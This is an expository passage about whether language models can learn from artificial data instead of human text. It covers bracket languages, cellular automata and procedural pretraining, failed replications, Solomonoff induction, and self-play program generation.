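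The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-2 on patterns generated by different rules, then froze everything except the input and output layers and trained those on visual puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on uniform or repetitive patterns generally did worst. Complex patterns worked better, but several of the most chaotic rules gave poor results on the harder puzzles and chess. The researchers conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. Their evidence is much narrower, since even the chess test only measured how well the models predicted the next move in recorded games. The results do suggest that useful training data has to be hard to predict but still predictable, which would rule out random data such as a log of dice rolls.

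The more practical question is whether such data helps a model learn text. In pre-pretraining, a model first learns to predict artificial sequences and then goes through ordinary pretraining on text. Researchers have tried several kinds of sequence:

- *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) used formal languages made of brackets, in which every opening bracket must eventually have a matching closing one.
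- Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used the results of simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates.
- Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible values. A small random neural network supplied the rule, with a new network for each sequence, so the model had to infer the rule from context.
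- Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used logical derivations, in which the model had to predict the next step from the premises to the conclusion.

| Artificial data | Largest model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 1 billion parameters | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Simple procedures | 1.3 billion | Same loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics |
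| Neural cellular automata | 3 billion | 1.6 times faster learning and 6% lower perplexity |
| Logical derivations | 254 million | 80% average accuracy on language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens, but only 1% lower final perplexity |

The result for neural cellular automata looks the most impressive, because it comes from the largest model and took only 164 million artificial tokens. Training first on these tokens worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. A 6% reduction in perplexity equals about 0.09 bits per token. In the logic experiment, the model with artificial training scored 87.4% on the language tasks, ten points above the model trained on text alone. But Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with artificial training had reached 80%, which favors those models.

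Later tests have weakened the case considerably. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on brackets before text in six European languages, with two ways of dividing the text into tokens and three training runs for each setup. For their smallest models, brackets helped in all three runs in 20 of 48 setups and hurt in all three in 6. In the other 22, the outcome depended on the run. English did best, with brackets helping in all three runs in seven of its eight setups. The original claim of 33% rested on a single run in English.

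Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments with neural cellular automata and got nearly the same benefit, 5.4% lower perplexity. They then shrank the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, from a typical size of 1 to 0.02. This improved the model that hadn't been trained on automata by 9.0% and eliminated the difference between the two models. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from making up for poor starting values.

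They also asked whether artificial data is worth its computation. Adding it to a fixed amount of text helped when there were 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not when there were 1 billion. Replacing some of the training on text with artificial data never lowered the text loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better than any of the artificial data. The models also began to forget the artificial sequences as soon as training on text started. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve text prediction.

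These experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters and didn't include the logical derivations. Artificial data may also build particular skills that don't show up in the average loss, as images did for stacking blocks. But nobody has shown that it can replace a large share of the text used to train a well-tuned model, and one billion tokens is less than a ten-thousandth of a leading model's training data.

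### Every computable sequence

Brackets and automata are narrow choices, and a broader collection of programs might teach more. The broadest possible choice is every program, and there is a theory of what a perfect predictor would do with it. Ray Solomonoff worked it out in the 1960s, and it is now called Solomonoff induction:

1. Consider every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far.
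2. Give each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so that shorter explanations count for more.
3. Let the programs vote on the next symbol in proportion to their weights.
4. When the symbol arrives, drop the programs that got it wrong.

In symbols, the probability of seeing a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. Suppose only two programs fit so far, one of 10 bits and one of 14, and they disagree about what comes next. The shorter one has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of 16/17, or 94%.

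Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors* that if a program N bits long produces the sequence, this method makes fewer than N mistakes and then predicts perfectly forever. It would work for a fluid simulation or a film, as long as some program generates it. But no computer can carry out the method, because there are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing anything. No general procedure can identify all of those in advance.

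A neural network can approximate Solomonoff induction without running all the programs. A network trained on sequences from many sources gets the lowest loss by averaging all the sources' predictions, weighting each source by how common it is and how well it fits the sequence so far. If the sources are programs written by flipping a coin for each bit, a particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 2¹⁰ tries, which is also its weight in Solomonoff's formula. A perfect network trained on enough of the outputs of these programs would therefore make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction.

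Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with a minimal programming language, stopping each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted the outputs better. The networks were also slightly more accurate than chance on 15 other problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

### Why unlimited data isn't enough

In the limit, this task seems to meet the difficulty condition, since a predictor of every computable sequence could also learn to predict human writing, given enough of it. It meets the data condition better than any other task, because a computer can generate random bits and run programs indefinitely, but it fails the scaling condition.

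At 256 symbols per program, ten trillion symbols come from about 39 billion programs, or roughly 2³⁵. A particular program much longer than 35 bits will probably never appear, and one of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed letters, would come up once in 10³⁰ samples. Training will never reach a program that writes the works of Shakespeare, though Grau-Moya and colleagues mention that one exists. They acknowledge that random programs needn't favor the tasks people care about, whereas books and online conversations come from people and fit those tasks well.

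A network might still learn enough from short programs to cope with longer ones. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show why this isn't guaranteed. Let η be the network's excess loss compared with the ideal predictor, averaged over all the sources, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for one particular source. Ignoring constant factors, the network's total error on that source can be as large as

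K + η · 2^K.

If η is 0.001 bits and K is 50, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 50, while the network's can be about a trillion. Averaged over all sources, the network's extra error is only about η, so its training loss would look excellent. This is an extreme form of the murderer's name problem, because each additional bit of complexity makes a source half as common.

The formula describes the worst case, and real networks may do far better because complicated programs share parts with simple ones. Li and Teng also prove that the penalty stays small if the sources that matter aren't too rare in the training data. Human text meets this condition for the subjects people write about.

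Another remedy is to search for useful programs instead of sampling them at random. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), two networks start from random parameters. One, the generator, writes programs, and the other, the learner, predicts their output. The generator earns a reward when training on a program would move the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. The reward is small for pure noise, which moves the parameters in no consistent direction, and for output the learner can already predict well.

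The generator produced the Fibonacci sequence and the powers of three within a few hundred rounds. The researchers found neither in 164 million blindly sampled programs. The learner also became better at predicting English text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on, and its loss fell along power laws as computation increased. The learner improved much more slowly with blind sampling. It could also pick up tasks from examples, and reached almost 100% at reversing strings.

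This is the best evidence that a model can get some of the benefits of pretraining from computation alone. But the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers chose some training settings using the loss on web text and DNA. Sequences from artificial grammars also worked better than self-play for predicting text and code, though worse for images and sound.

### Learning how to learn and learning what people know

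Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model gets from data into two parts. Universal structure includes patterns that turn up almost everywhere, such as copying, repetition and nesting. Contingent information consists of facts about one particular world, like the capital of Mongolia. They extend the Chinchilla law accordingly:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where D_c is the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure. Self-play can increase D_u indefinitely, but D_c doesn't grow, so the B term stays in the loss however long training lasts. The researchers therefore don't regard their method as a replacement for natural data.

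The other experiments also fit this division. Evo2 learned from context without training on anything people wrote, so a language model's ability to do the same comes more from next-token prediction on rich data than from language. Text teaches this skill along with facts. In the experiments by Stern and colleagues, artificial sequences no longer helped once the model had trained on a billion tokens of text, perhaps because the text had already taught it most of what brackets and automata could.

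Only part of human reasoning is independent of the world we live in. The rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q" holds in any world, and a program can generate endless examples of it. But lawyers also have to judge which precedents matter, and mathematicians have to judge which conjectures are worth a year's work. People developed these habits over centuries for problems in their own world. Jiang and colleagues hope that training on procedures first will help separate reasoning from knowledge, but a model that has learned only to sort and copy still has to learn this kind of judgment from another source.

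A good enough learner could work from a short manual placed in its input, without knowing anything in advance. For general capability, however, the input would have to contain much of what an educated person knows, and the self-play models could read only 4,096 bytes at a time, about two pages. Even Solomonoff induction would have to learn this knowledge from the text as it went along. Its limit on mistakes is the length of the program behind the sequence, and for human writing that program would have to contain an enormous number of facts that no amount of computation could derive.
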